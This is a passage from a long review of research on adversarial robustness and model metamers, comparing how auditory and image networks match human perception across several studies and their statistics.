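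Ordinary training cannot correct this because b never varies in natural stimuli, so its weight keeps its random initial value. Real networks have more parameters than the training data can determine, so, as Feather and colleagues point out, training finds one of many functions that fit the data.

### Playing one network's metamers to the others

Other networks should recognize metamers that listeners cannot if the mismatch with people came from invariances that all these networks share, but should fail too if it came from invariances specific to the network that generated the metamers.

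In their 2019 paper, Feather and colleagues found that other networks became worse at recognizing metamers from deeper stages, at roughly the same stages as listeners did. For the 2023 study, they made the comparison with all 17 auditory networks. They gave each network's metamers from the listening experiments to the other 16 and averaged the accuracy of those 16.

When listeners recognized a stage's metamers well, other networks usually did too. Feather and colleagues report rank correlations of at least 0.86 for both sound and images (P < 0.001). The sound comparison covers 144 stages, eight in each of the nine versions of CochResNet50 and nine in each of the eight versions of CochCNN9. The image comparison covers 219 stages.

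Some of this correlation reflects depth. Metamers from early stages closely resemble the reference, so almost any recognizer will do well on them, while metamers from the final stages are hard for all recognizers. Seventeen of the 144 stages are also the same fixed cochleagram stage, counted once for each network. A stricter test would correlate the two kinds of recognition separately at each stage. The comparison between training methods partly does this, because it uses the same stages of the same architecture.

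Even so, a strong correlation is useful because researchers could test a new network's metamers on a set of existing networks and discard unpromising designs before recruiting any listeners. For sound, the evidence for this shortcut comes from only two architectures, and both use the same cochleagram and training recordings.

### What adversarial training removes

Other networks recognized metamers from the adversarially trained versions of CochResNet50 better than those from the ordinarily trained version. The evidence for this advantage was stronger for the two versions trained on cochleagram perturbations (P < 0.001) than for the three trained on waveform perturbations (P = 0.011). Feather and colleagues obtained these P values by averaging recognition over networks and stages and then shuffling the training labels 10,000 times.

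They conclude that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances. If it had only replaced them with new ones, the metamers would not transfer better. Suppose training changed the first network in the example from a + b to a + d, where d is another number that is always 0 in natural stimuli. The new metamers would then use d as a substitute for a, and a network that ignores d would fail to recognize them just as often as before. Better transfer therefore implies that the total number of idiosyncratic invariances has fallen, although training could still have added a few while removing many.

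Another possibility is that adversarially trained networks acquire new invariances in common. Nine of the 17 networks had adversarial training, so they might recognize each other's metamers for reasons unrelated to human hearing. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people in the listening experiments also found the metamers from most of these nine networks easier to recognize. Repeating the transfer test with only the other eight networks as recognizers would settle the question.

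The three-number example suggests how the removal could work. Suppose an attacker can change the stimulus by up to 0.8 in L2 norm. If the network computes a + b, the most harmful change to (2, 0, 0) lowers a and b by 0.57 each, so the result drops to 0.87 and the answer becomes "no". If the network computes only a, the result drops to 1.2 and the answer remains "yes". The weight on b lets the attacker lower the result further, so adversarial training would push that weight towards 0. Once it reaches 0, the stimulus (0, 2, 0) is no longer a metamer of (2, 0, 0).

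This works because the same weight makes the network sensitive to b near natural stimuli and lets b substitute for a far from them. The robust model in the previous section, which took the larger of two numbers, had an unwanted invariance without extra sensitivity near natural stimuli, so adversarial training would not have removed it. If real networks have both kinds of invariance, adversarial training should remove only some of them. That would fit the partial gains in recognition and their loose relationship with robustness, but nobody has tested it directly.

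In image networks, idiosyncratic invariances can also decrease without adversarial training. Other networks recognized intermediate-stage metamers from LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet with reduced aliasing, better than those from standard AlexNet or VOneAlexNet (P < 0.0001). LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet were about equally robust, so robustness cannot explain the difference in how well their metamers were recognized.

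### Why metamers transfer better for sound than for images

In the 2023 study, which compared ordinarily trained networks, metamers from CochResNet50 transferred better to other auditory networks than metamers from ResNet50 did to other image networks. Feather and colleagues suggest that the shared cochleagram stage may explain this. Training never changes this stage, so it has the same invariances in every auditory network. A sound that reproduces the reference's cochleagram exactly is a metamer for all 17 networks at every stage. Image networks learn even their first filters, so their invariances can differ from the first stage onward.

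The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The 2023 comparison also involved 29 image networks with many architectures, including transformers, some of which had learned from much larger datasets or without labels. The auditory networks had only two architectures and one dataset, which alone would make them more alike.

It is also unclear whether the cochleagram could have such a large effect. It discards little, and listeners recognize its metamers easily, so its invariances cannot account for what late stages discard. It might still make late stages more similar across networks by giving them all the same compressed input. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a word recognizer that learns its own filters from the waveform, then comparing how well metamers transfer between those copies with how well they transfer between copies that share a cochleagram.

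### Does adversarial training only make metamers smoother?

Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like noise. Perhaps ordinary networks already represent words or objects much as people do but also respond to fine detail, and the optimization that generates metamers fills them with that detail. If so, smoothing the metamers should make them easier to recognize by as much as adversarial training does.

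Feather and colleagues tested this with an ordinarily trained AlexNet and photographs. They added two penalties to the synthesis loss, following a well-known 2015 method by Mahendran and Vedaldi for visualizing image networks. One discourages extreme pixel values. The other adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

R = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]

A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while a gradual rise over the same four pixels (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) has a penalty of ⅓. The search therefore has to balance matching the activations against keeping the picture smooth.

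The researchers had to choose the strength of the smoothness penalty by hand. At the strongest setting, 100 times the weakest, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first stage met the matching criteria, so they used weaker penalties at early stages and the strongest at late ones. They set the other penalty to the value that seemed to make a few examples easiest to recognize. Because the pictures were greyer than expected, they repeated the synthesis with an initial step 16 times as large. These choices gave the smoothness explanation a good chance to succeed.

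In a test with twenty people, the penalties made metamers from the ordinary network much more recognizable with both step sizes (F > 131, partial η² > 0.87). But metamers made without any penalty from an adversarially trained AlexNet were even more recognizable (F > 80, partial η² > 0.81). Smoothness may account for part of the benefit of adversarial training in image networks, but not all of it. The smoothed metamers also tended to match the activations less closely and remained far less recognizable than photographs.

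Even if smoothing had worked perfectly, it would not have shown that the ordinary network shares human invariances, because a penalty only steers the search towards smooth metamers. The noisy ones still exist, and the network still responds to them as it does to the photograph.

No one appears to have run this experiment for sound, so the smoothness explanation is still open for auditory networks. Feather and colleagues note that it is not obvious what penalty to use. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but neighbouring values in a waveform need not. At 20,000 values per second, a 5,000-hertz component of an "s" completes a cycle every four values, so a penalty on differences between neighbouring values would suppress the "s" along with the noise. Smoothing the cochleagram over time would blur the short bursts in "t" and "k". A penalty based on a detailed model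 of speech could produce clear words even when matching the network's responses did not require them.

### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are unrecognizable because each network has its own idiosyncratic invariances, a stimulus that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this in 2025 with image networks.

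The three-number example shows the expected effect. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0, 0) and has to match only the network that computes a + b. It raises a and b equally and stops at (1, 1, 0), which a person rejects because a is not greater than 1. If it also has to match the network that computes a + c, it stops near (1.33, 0.67, 0.67), which a person accepts. The search raises a more than b or c because a is part of both sums. With four networks that each add a different number to a, a reaches 1.6.

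In the 2025 study, the search cycled through a set of three or four networks for 40,000 steps, taking ten steps to match each network before moving to the next. The researchers matched activations at stages 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network, then tested the resulting images on about 25 networks they had not used in the synthesis.

At the 80% stage, those networks gave the metamers the same label as the reference about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments. The researchers also made metamers at the 50% stage for 100 random sets of two to ten networks, mixing architectures and training methods. Networks outside each set recognized these metamers 75% of the time on average. Both results support the idea that matching more networks leaves fewer idiosyncratic invariances for the search to exploit.

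Sets of convolutional networks produced recognizable metamers at the 80% stage, but sets of ordinarily trained transformers did not. Sets of robust transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognize. Transformers may therefore share some invariances that convolutional networks lack, in which case combining several transformers would not remove those invariances.

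This is weaker evidence about people than about networks. The study had no human viewers, so its claims about what people would recognize rest on the researchers' impressions and on measures of image quality. It also did not cover the final stages, where metamers are usually hardest to recognize. Finding a recognizable metamer does not rule out unrecognizable ones in the same set. In the example, a person rejects (0, 2, 2) even though it matches both networks perfectly.

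An auditory version would be fairly easy to make from the existing networks, since CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 receive the same waveform. If listeners recognized the joint metamers much better than metamers of either network alone, that would be direct evidence that idiosyncratic invariances make auditory metamers unrecognizable.

### Could people have idiosyncratic invariances too?

The reviewer who asked whether other people would recognize a sound made to match one person's brain pointed to the 2019 paper, in which Feather and colleagues found that metamers often fail to transfer between networks. Metamers might also fail to transfer between brains. If so, even an exact copy of one listener's auditory system would fail the metamer test when other people listened.

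Adversarial training and reduced aliasing made these invariances less common. This answers the objection that every system that recognizes words must have them in large numbers, but it doesn't answer weaker versions of that objection. Feather and colleagues say they tried only a few changes and that others might reduce the invariances further. But every network in the study still had late-stage metamers that people recognized less well than natural stimuli.

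Colour matching provides a little evidence that people share invariances, because two lights that match for one person with normal colour vision usually match, at least approximately, for another. But these invariances arise in the eye's cone cells, and networks also agree with each other at their early stages. The objection concerns later processing, for which there is no comparable human evidence.

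Researchers may be able to partly test whether people have idiosyncratic invariances. They could fit a model to predict one person's brain responses to sound, synthesize sounds for which the model predicts the same responses as for a spoken word, and play them to that person and to others. If only that person recognized the word, this would suggest that people do have idiosyncratic invariances. If nobody recognized it, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have idiosyncratic invariances of its own.

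Even if the reviewer is right, the test is still useful for comparing networks. Listeners recognize metamers from some networks much better than those from others, and a general property of recognition systems would not explain that difference. The mismatch also matters when these networks are used in practice. For example, an engineer might train a speech-enhancement system until a recognition network responds to its output as it would to clean speech. If the network has an unwanted invariance, the system could meet this goal with a sound that no listener finds clear.

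### Other possible causes

Texture bias, the tendency to classify objects by surface texture more than by shape, might explain why image networks learn idiosyncratic invariances that brains perhaps do not. Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. People found these networks' late-stage metamers about as unrecognizable as those of the ordinary networks, and the difference between the two kinds of training did not vary reliably from stage to stage (P = 0.979 for ResNet50 and P = 0.487 for AlexNet). Texture bias is therefore not a sufficient explanation.

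Another proposal is that brains keep variables such as the speaker's voice and represent them separately from the word. Suppose a sound consists of two numbers, x and y, and the word depends on x + y while the voice depends on x − y. A network that keeps only x + y has the same activation for (2, 1) and (0, 3). A system that keeps both x + y and x − y can still identify the word from x + y alone, so its decision does not depend on the voice. But it represents (2, 1) as (3, 1) and (0, 3) as (3, −3), so the two sounds are not metamers at that stage. Feather and colleagues describe this as invariant classification without invariant representations.

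This could explain why people recognize so few metamers from intermediate and late stages. It explains less about the final stage, because any system that identifies words must eventually discard information about the voice. Metamers matched there would be recognizable only if the system had separated out the same word information that people use. Training on several tasks might encourage this separation, though training the 2019 network on two tasks was not enough.

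The remaining proposal concerns what networks learn to estimate. The networks in the metamer experiments are mostly discriminative. A discriminative word recognizer estimates how probable each word is, given a sound, while a generative model estimates how probable the sound is, given a word. Suppose "bird" and "burn" are the only two words and are equally common. A generative model gives a clear recording of "bird" a likelihood of 10⁻³ under "bird" and 10⁻⁵ under "burn". It gives a burst of noise likelihoods of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹. The ratio is 100 to 1 in both cases, so a discriminative model based on the same likelihoods would give "bird" a probability of about 99% for both sounds, and the two could be metamers at its final stage. They would not match in the generative model, because its likelihoods for the noise are a million times lower than for the recording.

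The example assumes that the model's likelihoods are accurate for sounds far from its training data, which is hard to achieve. Feather and colleagues think generative models are likely to reduce the mismatch, and they cite signs of better agreement with people on small-scale tasks. But in 2023 they knew of no way to build generative models that recognize words or objects as well as people do, so they could not test the idea with metamers.

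## Does robustness bring other signs of human-like hearing?

There is little evidence so far that more robust auditory networks resemble human hearing beyond their metamers. Few studies have both varied the robustness of auditory networks and compared them with people on anything else.

### Predicting brain responses

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks with more recognizable metamers also predict brain activity better. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from an earlier experiment, in which eight people listened to 165 two-second natural sounds, including speech, music, animal calls and machinery. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity, in small volumes of the brain called voxels. For each stage of each network, the analysis ran as follows:

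1. Feed the 165 sounds to the network and average each activation over time.
2. Pick 83 of the sounds at random. For each voxel, find the weighted sum of activations that best matches its responses to those sounds, with a penalty on large weights to limit the fitting of noise.
3. Use the same weights to predict the voxel's responses to the other 82 sounds, and square the correlation between predicted and measured responses.
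4. Divide the result by the reliability of the voxel's responses and by the reliability of the predictions, because noisy measurements lower any correlation.
5. Repeat with ten random splits of the sounds and take the median.

For example, a squared correlation of 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.75 becomes 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 0.5. The researchers scored each network by the median across voxels at its best-predicting stage. To avoid choosing and scoring a stage on the same data, they chose each person's stage using the other seven people's results. They then compared each network's score with how well listeners had recognized its metamers from the best-predicting stage.

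Across the 17 auditory networks, how well a network predicted brain responses did not correlate significantly with how recognizable its metamers were. The correlation was −0.06 for the auditory cortex as a whole (P = 1.0 after Bonferroni correction) and 0.58 in voxels that respond more strongly to German speech than to the same speech in scrambled order (corrected P = 0.08). Regions selective for frequency, pitch and music showed no significant correlation either. A second method, which compares how similar pairs of sounds are in the network and in the brain, led to the same conclusion.

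Feather and colleagues call the correlation in the speech region modest and point out that it is well below the noise ceiling of 0.78, the highest correlation they could expect given the noise in both measures. They estimated the ceiling as the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities, √(0.80 × 0.76).

With only 17 networks, though, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.8, by a standard approximation. A strong link is therefore still possible in the speech region, where one would expect to find it for networks that recognize words. For the auditory cortex as a whole, the plausible range is about −0.5 to 0.4, so a strong positive link is unlikely.

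These results don't directly test whether robust networks predict the brain better. The 17 networks differ in robustness, but the reported correlations relate brain prediction to metamers. We also can't infer the answer from the correlation of 0.63 between robustness and metamer recognizability. Even if the same recognizability scores had been used for the correlation of −0.06 with brain prediction, the correlation between robustness and brain prediction could be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.74. The scores came from different stages, so they constrain it even less. Other researchers could calculate the missing correlation, since the voxel responses are also public.

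Skrill's 2025 comparison is closer to a direct test. It covers only one pair of networks, but the two predicted brain responses similarly, so there is no sign of a large benefit from adversarial training.

### What brain prediction can miss

A network could become much more human-like without predicting these brain responses any better, because all 165 sounds were natural. For example, the earlier network that computes a + b, where b is always 0 in natural sounds, would perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to a. If adversarial training removed the network's use of b, its metamers would improve but its predictions of the voxel's responses would stay the same.

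A model can also predict brain responses well when some of its activations have no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give those activations a low weight, whereas a metamer has to match every activation at its stage. Averaging over time hides further differences because it removes the order of speech sounds, as it does in the spectrotemporal filterbank. The averaging is still reasonable for fMRI, which is too slow to follow individual speech sounds.

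For these reasons, if robust and standard networks predicted brain responses equally well, that would be weak evidence that robustness has no effect on how a network processes sound. A clear improvement in prediction would be more informative, but nobody has reported one for these auditory networks.

### Adding noise to the cochleagram

Nerve cells respond slightly differently each time the same stimulus occurs. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* describes an experiment that imitated this variability by adding random noise to the cochleagram of CochResNet50. To vary robustness directly, the experiment compared an ordinary network, networks with different amounts of noise, and one adversarially trained on waveform perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.001.

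The researchers added independent Gaussian noise to every cochleagram value. They tried standard deviations from 0.03125 to 0.5, doubling the noise each time, and measured how many words each network recognized when an attacker perturbed the waveform. Robustness peaked at a standard deviation of 0.125, where the average cochleagram value was only 1.1 times as large as the noise. More noise made the networks less robust because it obscured the speech.

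With this amount of noise, the network was only slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks than the adversarially trained one, and training it took about 18 hours instead of 114 on eight graphics processors. Under L2 attacks, which neither network was trained on, the noisy network again did better than the ordinary one, but the adversarially trained network did best.

Noise can make a network seem more robust than it is because the attacker's gradient calculation gives a different answer each time. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged the gradient over eight samples of noise at every step. They also checked that attacks became more effective with more steps, as they should if the gradients are useful. When they switched the noise off and attacked again, the network was less robust than with the noise on but still more robust than the ordinary network, so training with noise must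 have changed its weights in a way that made it more robust.

### Why the noise helps

When the noise is on, it can hide a small perturbation. Suppose a perturbation changes the cochleagram by an L2 distance d, and each value has noise with standard deviation σ. By a general property of Gaussian noise, the probability that the network gives any particular answer can then change by at most

2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1,

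where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all 82,290 values shift by 0.0001, d is about 0.029. With σ = 0.125, the probability of the correct word can fall by at most 9 percentage points. If they all shift by 0.001, d is 0.29 and the limit rises to 75 points, which is hardly any protection.

The researchers tested this overlap on ten clips. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish noisy cochleagrams of the original clip from those of its perturbed versions. The classifier made more errors when the perturbations were smaller, which fits the idea that noise hides weak attacks better than strong ones.

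Training with noise could help a network resist adversarial attacks even after the noise is gone. If a word's score is a weighted sum of cochleagram values with weights w, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value typically changes the score by σ‖w‖. An attack of L2 size ε can change it by up to ε‖w‖. To recognize words reliably in noise, the network has to keep ‖w‖ small compared with the gap between the scores of the correct word and its rivals, which also limits the effect of an attack.

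The size of the noise probably explains why this result seems to conflict with the random-perturbation controls of 2023. Feather and colleagues describe random perturbations as typically ineffective against attacks, but those applied to the cochleagram in the controls had an L2 norm of only 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 has a norm of about 0.125 × √82,290 = 36, almost as large as the average cochleagram's norm of 40.65.

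Metamers from networks trained with such strong noise would be worth testing, though they might not be more recognizable. VOneAlexNet, an image network with added noise, was about as robust as a network with reduced aliasing, but its metamers were much less recognizable.

### The shape of the activations

*Neural Population Geometry* also examined how adversarial training and noise change a network's activations. If we treat each activation at a stage as a coordinate, every sound becomes a point in a high-dimensional space. The researchers made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 clips, so each clip became a cloud of 50 points, which they call a manifold. If the perturbations had no effect on the activations, every cloud would shrink to a point.

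They described the clouds with two measures:

- **Width** is the cloud's effective radius multiplied by the square root of its effective number of dimensions. A cloud with a radius of 1 in four dimensions has the same width as one with a radius of 0.5 in 16 dimensions (1 × 2 = 0.5 × 4).
- **Capacity** is the largest number of clouds, per activation, that a linear boundary can usually separate when each cloud is assigned to one of two groups at random. It ranges from 2 for single points down to 0.04 for clouds of 50 points that are as hard to separate as possible.

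In the adversarially trained network, the clouds became insensitive to the perturbations only at average pooling, near the end. The network trained with noise showed a similar pattern when the researchers switched the noise off. With the noise on, its capacity was much lower at late stages, because noise spreads out the activations even for an unperturbed clip. For unperturbed clips, its capacity was 0.10 at the noisy cochleagram and 0.81 at average pooling, compared with 2 for a network without noise.

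Perturbing the clips hardly reduced the noisy network's capacity below these values, even as the perturbations grew. The two methods therefore seem to protect a network differently. Adversarial training makes the network's later activations less sensitive to a perturbation, while noise already makes the activations vary enough to mask the perturbation's effect.

The researchers also made a cloud for each of 50 words, using recordings of 50 speakers. Stronger attacks made these clouds wider and their centres more alike, so the words became harder to separate. These changes were smaller in the more robust networks. Noise also widened the clouds, which helps explain why too much noise harmed recognition.

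The paper concludes that a network with added noise learns a more human-like representation, because adversarial perturbations mislead it less easily. This is true in the limited sense that people also tolerate many such perturbations. But the auditory experiment included no listeners or brain recordings, and the paper acknowledges that successful such attacks on sound are often audible. The researchers had no suitable recordings from auditory neurons, so they chose the noise level that gave the most robustness. The experiment is good evidence about how networks become robust, but it doesn't show that their activations became more like the brain's.

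### Sound classifiers and their gradients

Robustness research on audio often aims instead to protect a system from attackers. Alfonso Sallo and Esmaeilpour varied robustness by adversarially training six architectures on time-frequency pictures of environmental sounds. They judged the networks only by recognition accuracy and how often attacks succeeded, neither of which involves a listener.

A network's gradients could provide another sign of human-like hearing. The gradient of the score for the word "bird" shows which small changes to a sound would raise that score fastest. Following the gradient should make the word clearer to listeners if the network relies on the same cues they do, but mostly add noise if it relies on patterns that mean nothing to them.

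Auditory metamers provide some indirect evidence on this question, because nearly everything audible in them comes from the gradient steps used to generate them. When listeners recognize more of a network's metamers after it has been adversarially trained, those steps must be producing sounds more like speech.

However, those gradients come from matching the activations for a particular recording, and at most stages these activations contain far more detail than which word was spoken. The final stage is the closest to a pure word score, and its metamers were still very hard to recognize after adversarial training. The gain in metamer recognition is therefore only weak evidence that the gradients of word scores have become meaningful to listeners.

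A direct test could use the network's gradient to change a recording of one word so that the network's score for another word rises, then ask listeners what they hear. Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network would show whether robustness matters. Feather and colleagues did not run this test on their auditory networks, although it requires the same calculations that produce metamers and adversarial perturbations.

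### Starting from what listeners hear

The studies above made a network robust and then looked at its other properties. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from music on the reverse question, whether a network that agrees better with listeners is easier to make robust.

The researchers altered ten-second music clips in six ways: two kinds of broadband noise, noise in one frequency band, a change in pitch, a change in speed, and a reduced difference between loud and quiet parts. Two hundred volunteers took part in the listening tests. In one test, they heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one that sounded more like the original. The test paired each version with each of the other five, and a version's score was the number of times listeners chose it.

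Common measures of similarity agreed poorly with these choices. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the music with the energy of the alteration, had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the listeners' scores. This matters for adversarial training in general because an L2 limit also depends only on energy. Two perturbations of the same L2 size can sound very different, so the limit only roughly reflects which changes listeners would tolerate.

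Liu and colleagues then built a similarity model called PAMT, which passes activations from MERT, a network already trained on music, through a small transformer. Training pulled together the outputs for an original clip and its altered version and pushed apart those for different clips. The researchers left the listeners' choices out of the training loss but used agreement with listeners to decide when to stop training. On held-out test clips, the model's correlation with the listeners' choices was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a simpler network on top of MERT.

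Finally, they trained systems to identify cover songs and musical genres. They limited how far an attack could move a clip in the similarity model's output, rather than the attack's size in the waveform. The table shows performance under the most harmful of several attacks. The cover-song score is mean average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks every correct match above every incorrect one, and the genre score is the proportion correct.

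| Training | Similarity model's agreement with listeners | Cover songs under attack | Genres under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial, limit on the waveform | | 0.315 | 0.330 |
| Adversarial, simpler model on MERT | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0.402 |
| Adversarial, PAMT | 0.65 | 0.535 | 0.465 |

The similarity model that matched listeners more closely also produced the more robust systems. Performance without an attack stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for every defended system, so the gain in robustness did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

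This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that agreement with listeners caused the robustness. PAMT has a more powerful architecture than the simpler model and receives a description of each alteration during training. These advantages could improve both agreement and robustness without one causing the other. All the defended systems also had adversarial training, so Liu and colleagues did not show that a human-like measure of similarity is enough by itself to make a system robust.

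The training objective is also only loosely related to what people hear. It trains the model to treat a clip and its altered version as similar even when the pitch has shifted by as much as five semitones, a change most listeners would notice at once. With only six kinds of alteration, a model might score well mainly by learning which kinds usually sound worse. A stronger test would compare models that share an architecture and differ only in how closely their similarity judgements match those of listeners.

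### How far speech models are from listeners

Two studies from 2026 show that much newer models still have a large mismatch with human hearing. Neither study varied robustness, so they don't show whether adversarial training would reduce the mismatch.

People tend to associate some speech sounds with round shapes and others with pointed ones; most people match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, had eight speech language models rate 536 recorded nonsense words for roundness and pointedness, and compared their ratings with human listeners'. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's, and three models showed essentially no correlation. The human ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.84.

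The models also made little use of acoustic cues that influence people's ratings, such as how quickly a sound's energy falls off towards high frequencies. The models that accept images rated visible shapes much as people do, so their poor results with sound are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task.

In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) examined 43 speech and audio models, including Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They averaged each model's activations over ten recordings of each speaker, measured how similar the averages were between speakers, and compared these similarities with listeners' ratings of how alike the voices sounded. Agreement was partial and varied greatly between models. In many models it declined at later stages of the network, and further training on speech recognition made the decline steeper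 in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

A word recognizer may rightly discard the speaker's voice, so that decline is not necessarily a fault. But it does mean that a network can become better at one human task while moving further from human judgements on another. Adversarial training could have the same effect. Researchers could test this by running the speaker comparison on the 17 auditory networks of 2023, which would require only the existing voice recordings and similarity ratings.

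## Is the link between robustness and human-like perception specific to vision?

The link extends to hearing. Adversarial training makes both visual and auditory metamers easier for people to recognize, although the gain is more consistent for images. The evidence for hearing is also narrower, because all the listening tests used spoken words and small convolutional networks.

### Where the idea came from

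The idea came from image networks. In 2019, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 with a procedure close to metamer synthesis. They read a network's activations R just before the class scores. Then they started from one photograph, x₁, and searched for a change δ that would make its activations match those of another photograph, x₂:

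minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖ over δ.

With the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its activations nearly matched those of the target. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled the target, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class the network had never learned.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited the size of δ. A small δ was enough to bring the ordinary network's activations close to the target's. For the robust network, they needed a δ much larger than the perturbations used in training, so the training had an effect well beyond the changes it covered. They reasoned that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore should share more of people's invariances. Their evidence was example pictures and distances between activations, and they did not test whether viewers could recognize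 the pictures.

### The image experiment of 2023

Feather and colleagues ran that test with five adversarially trained networks (three versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet). They made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. On each trial, a viewer saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 300, then clicked one of 16 category icons. Twenty people viewed the metamers for each architecture.

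All five adversarially trained networks had more recognizable metamers than the ordinary version of the same architecture (F(1,19) > 104.61, partial η² > 0.85, P < 0.0001). Training with random perturbations of the same type and size did not have this effect, and the adversarially trained networks' metamers were more recognizable than those of the random controls by a similarly wide margin (F > 121.38, partial η² > 0.86).

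In a later experiment, Feather and colleagues made metamers at eight stages of AlexNet. People recognized last-stage metamers from the network adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 1 about as well as third-stage metamers from the random control. They recognized the control's last-stage metamers no better than chance.

People still recognized late-stage metamers from the adversarially trained networks less accurately than the photographs, even with only 16 categories to choose from. The experiment also did not explain why adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable. Feather said in the McGovern Institute's *Study*, a news article about the work, that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

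### Where the claim stands in vision

More recent work suggests that robust image networks only partly resemble human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagree. They adjusted the input of an image generator until, for example, one network gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures using four networks, then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

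Each network agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, whereas the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because the two networks compared on each trial always gave opposite answers. Every human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. Still, no network scored well above 50%, which was possible if others scored below it.

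Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with an individual viewer 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often.

These results do not contradict the metamer experiment. The study used pictures that were difficult for robust networks and included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improved agreement with people. In earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently. Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to the limits of adversarial training, which only controls how a network behaves near natural images and does not directly set the boundaries between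 categories far from them.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked the reverse question of whether image networks that resemble human and primate vision more closely are also more robust. Across 118 networks, the average score for similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. The average score for similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially tests of whether a network classifies objects by shape or by texture.

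Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks with the same kind of first block as VOneAlexNet because their attack could not run on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust such networks are. If so, VOneAlexNet might not be as robust as LowpassAlexNet, and the difference between the two networks' metamers would be weaker evidence against robustness as the cause.

### How the two senses compare

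The table compares the image and sound experiments of 2023.

| | Vision | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the category of the object in a picture | Name the word in the middle of a two-second clip |
| Chance level | 1 in 16 (6.25%) | 1 in 793 (0.13%) |
| Architectures | ResNet50, AlexNet | CochResNet50, CochCNN9 |
| Place of perturbation | Pixels | Waveform or cochleagram |
| Adversarial versions with a gain | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 for the waveform, 4 of 4 for the cochleagram |
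| Advantage over random perturbations | Clear in every comparison | Clear in four of six comparisons, weaker for CochResNet50 with waveform perturbations |
| What remained | Late-stage metamers less recognizable than photographs | Many late-stage metamers unrecognizable, with very low scores at the final stage |

The cochleagram experiments are the closest match to the image experiment because in both, the perturbed input goes straight into the network's first trained stage. With cochleagram perturbations, the gain was as consistent for sound as for images, so the weak waveform results for CochResNet50 need not reflect a difference between hearing and vision.

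#### Why the numbers are not comparable

Values of ε can't be compared directly between pictures and sounds. One ResNet50 version had an L2 limit of 3. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If their root-mean-square value is 0.5, the picture has a norm of about 194, and a perturbation of size 3 is 36 dB weaker than the picture.

But much of that norm comes from the picture's average brightness. If we subtract the average and the remaining values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the norm drops to 97 and the same perturbation is only 30 dB weaker than the picture. A waveform varies around zero, so subtracting its average barely changes its norm, and a perturbation of size 1 is 26 dB weaker than the speech. We can't tell from these figures whether a viewer would notice the change to the picture as easily as a listener would notice the change to the sound.

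Effect sizes are also hard to compare, because partial η² depends on how consistent a gain is as well as on its size. The same amount of information can also produce very different scores on the two tasks. Suppose a viewer can tell only that a metamer shows an animal. Five of the 16 categories are animals, so a guess among them is right 20% of the time. If a listener narrows the 793 words by the same factor, about 248 remain, and a guess is right only 0.4% of the time.

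Adversarial training could therefore preserve as much extra information in sounds as in pictures and still improve recognition much less. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking listeners to choose among 16 words that sound quite different. The existing results show whether recognition improved in each sense and whether it also improved with the random control, but not whether hearing or vision improved more.

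### The case for a general effect

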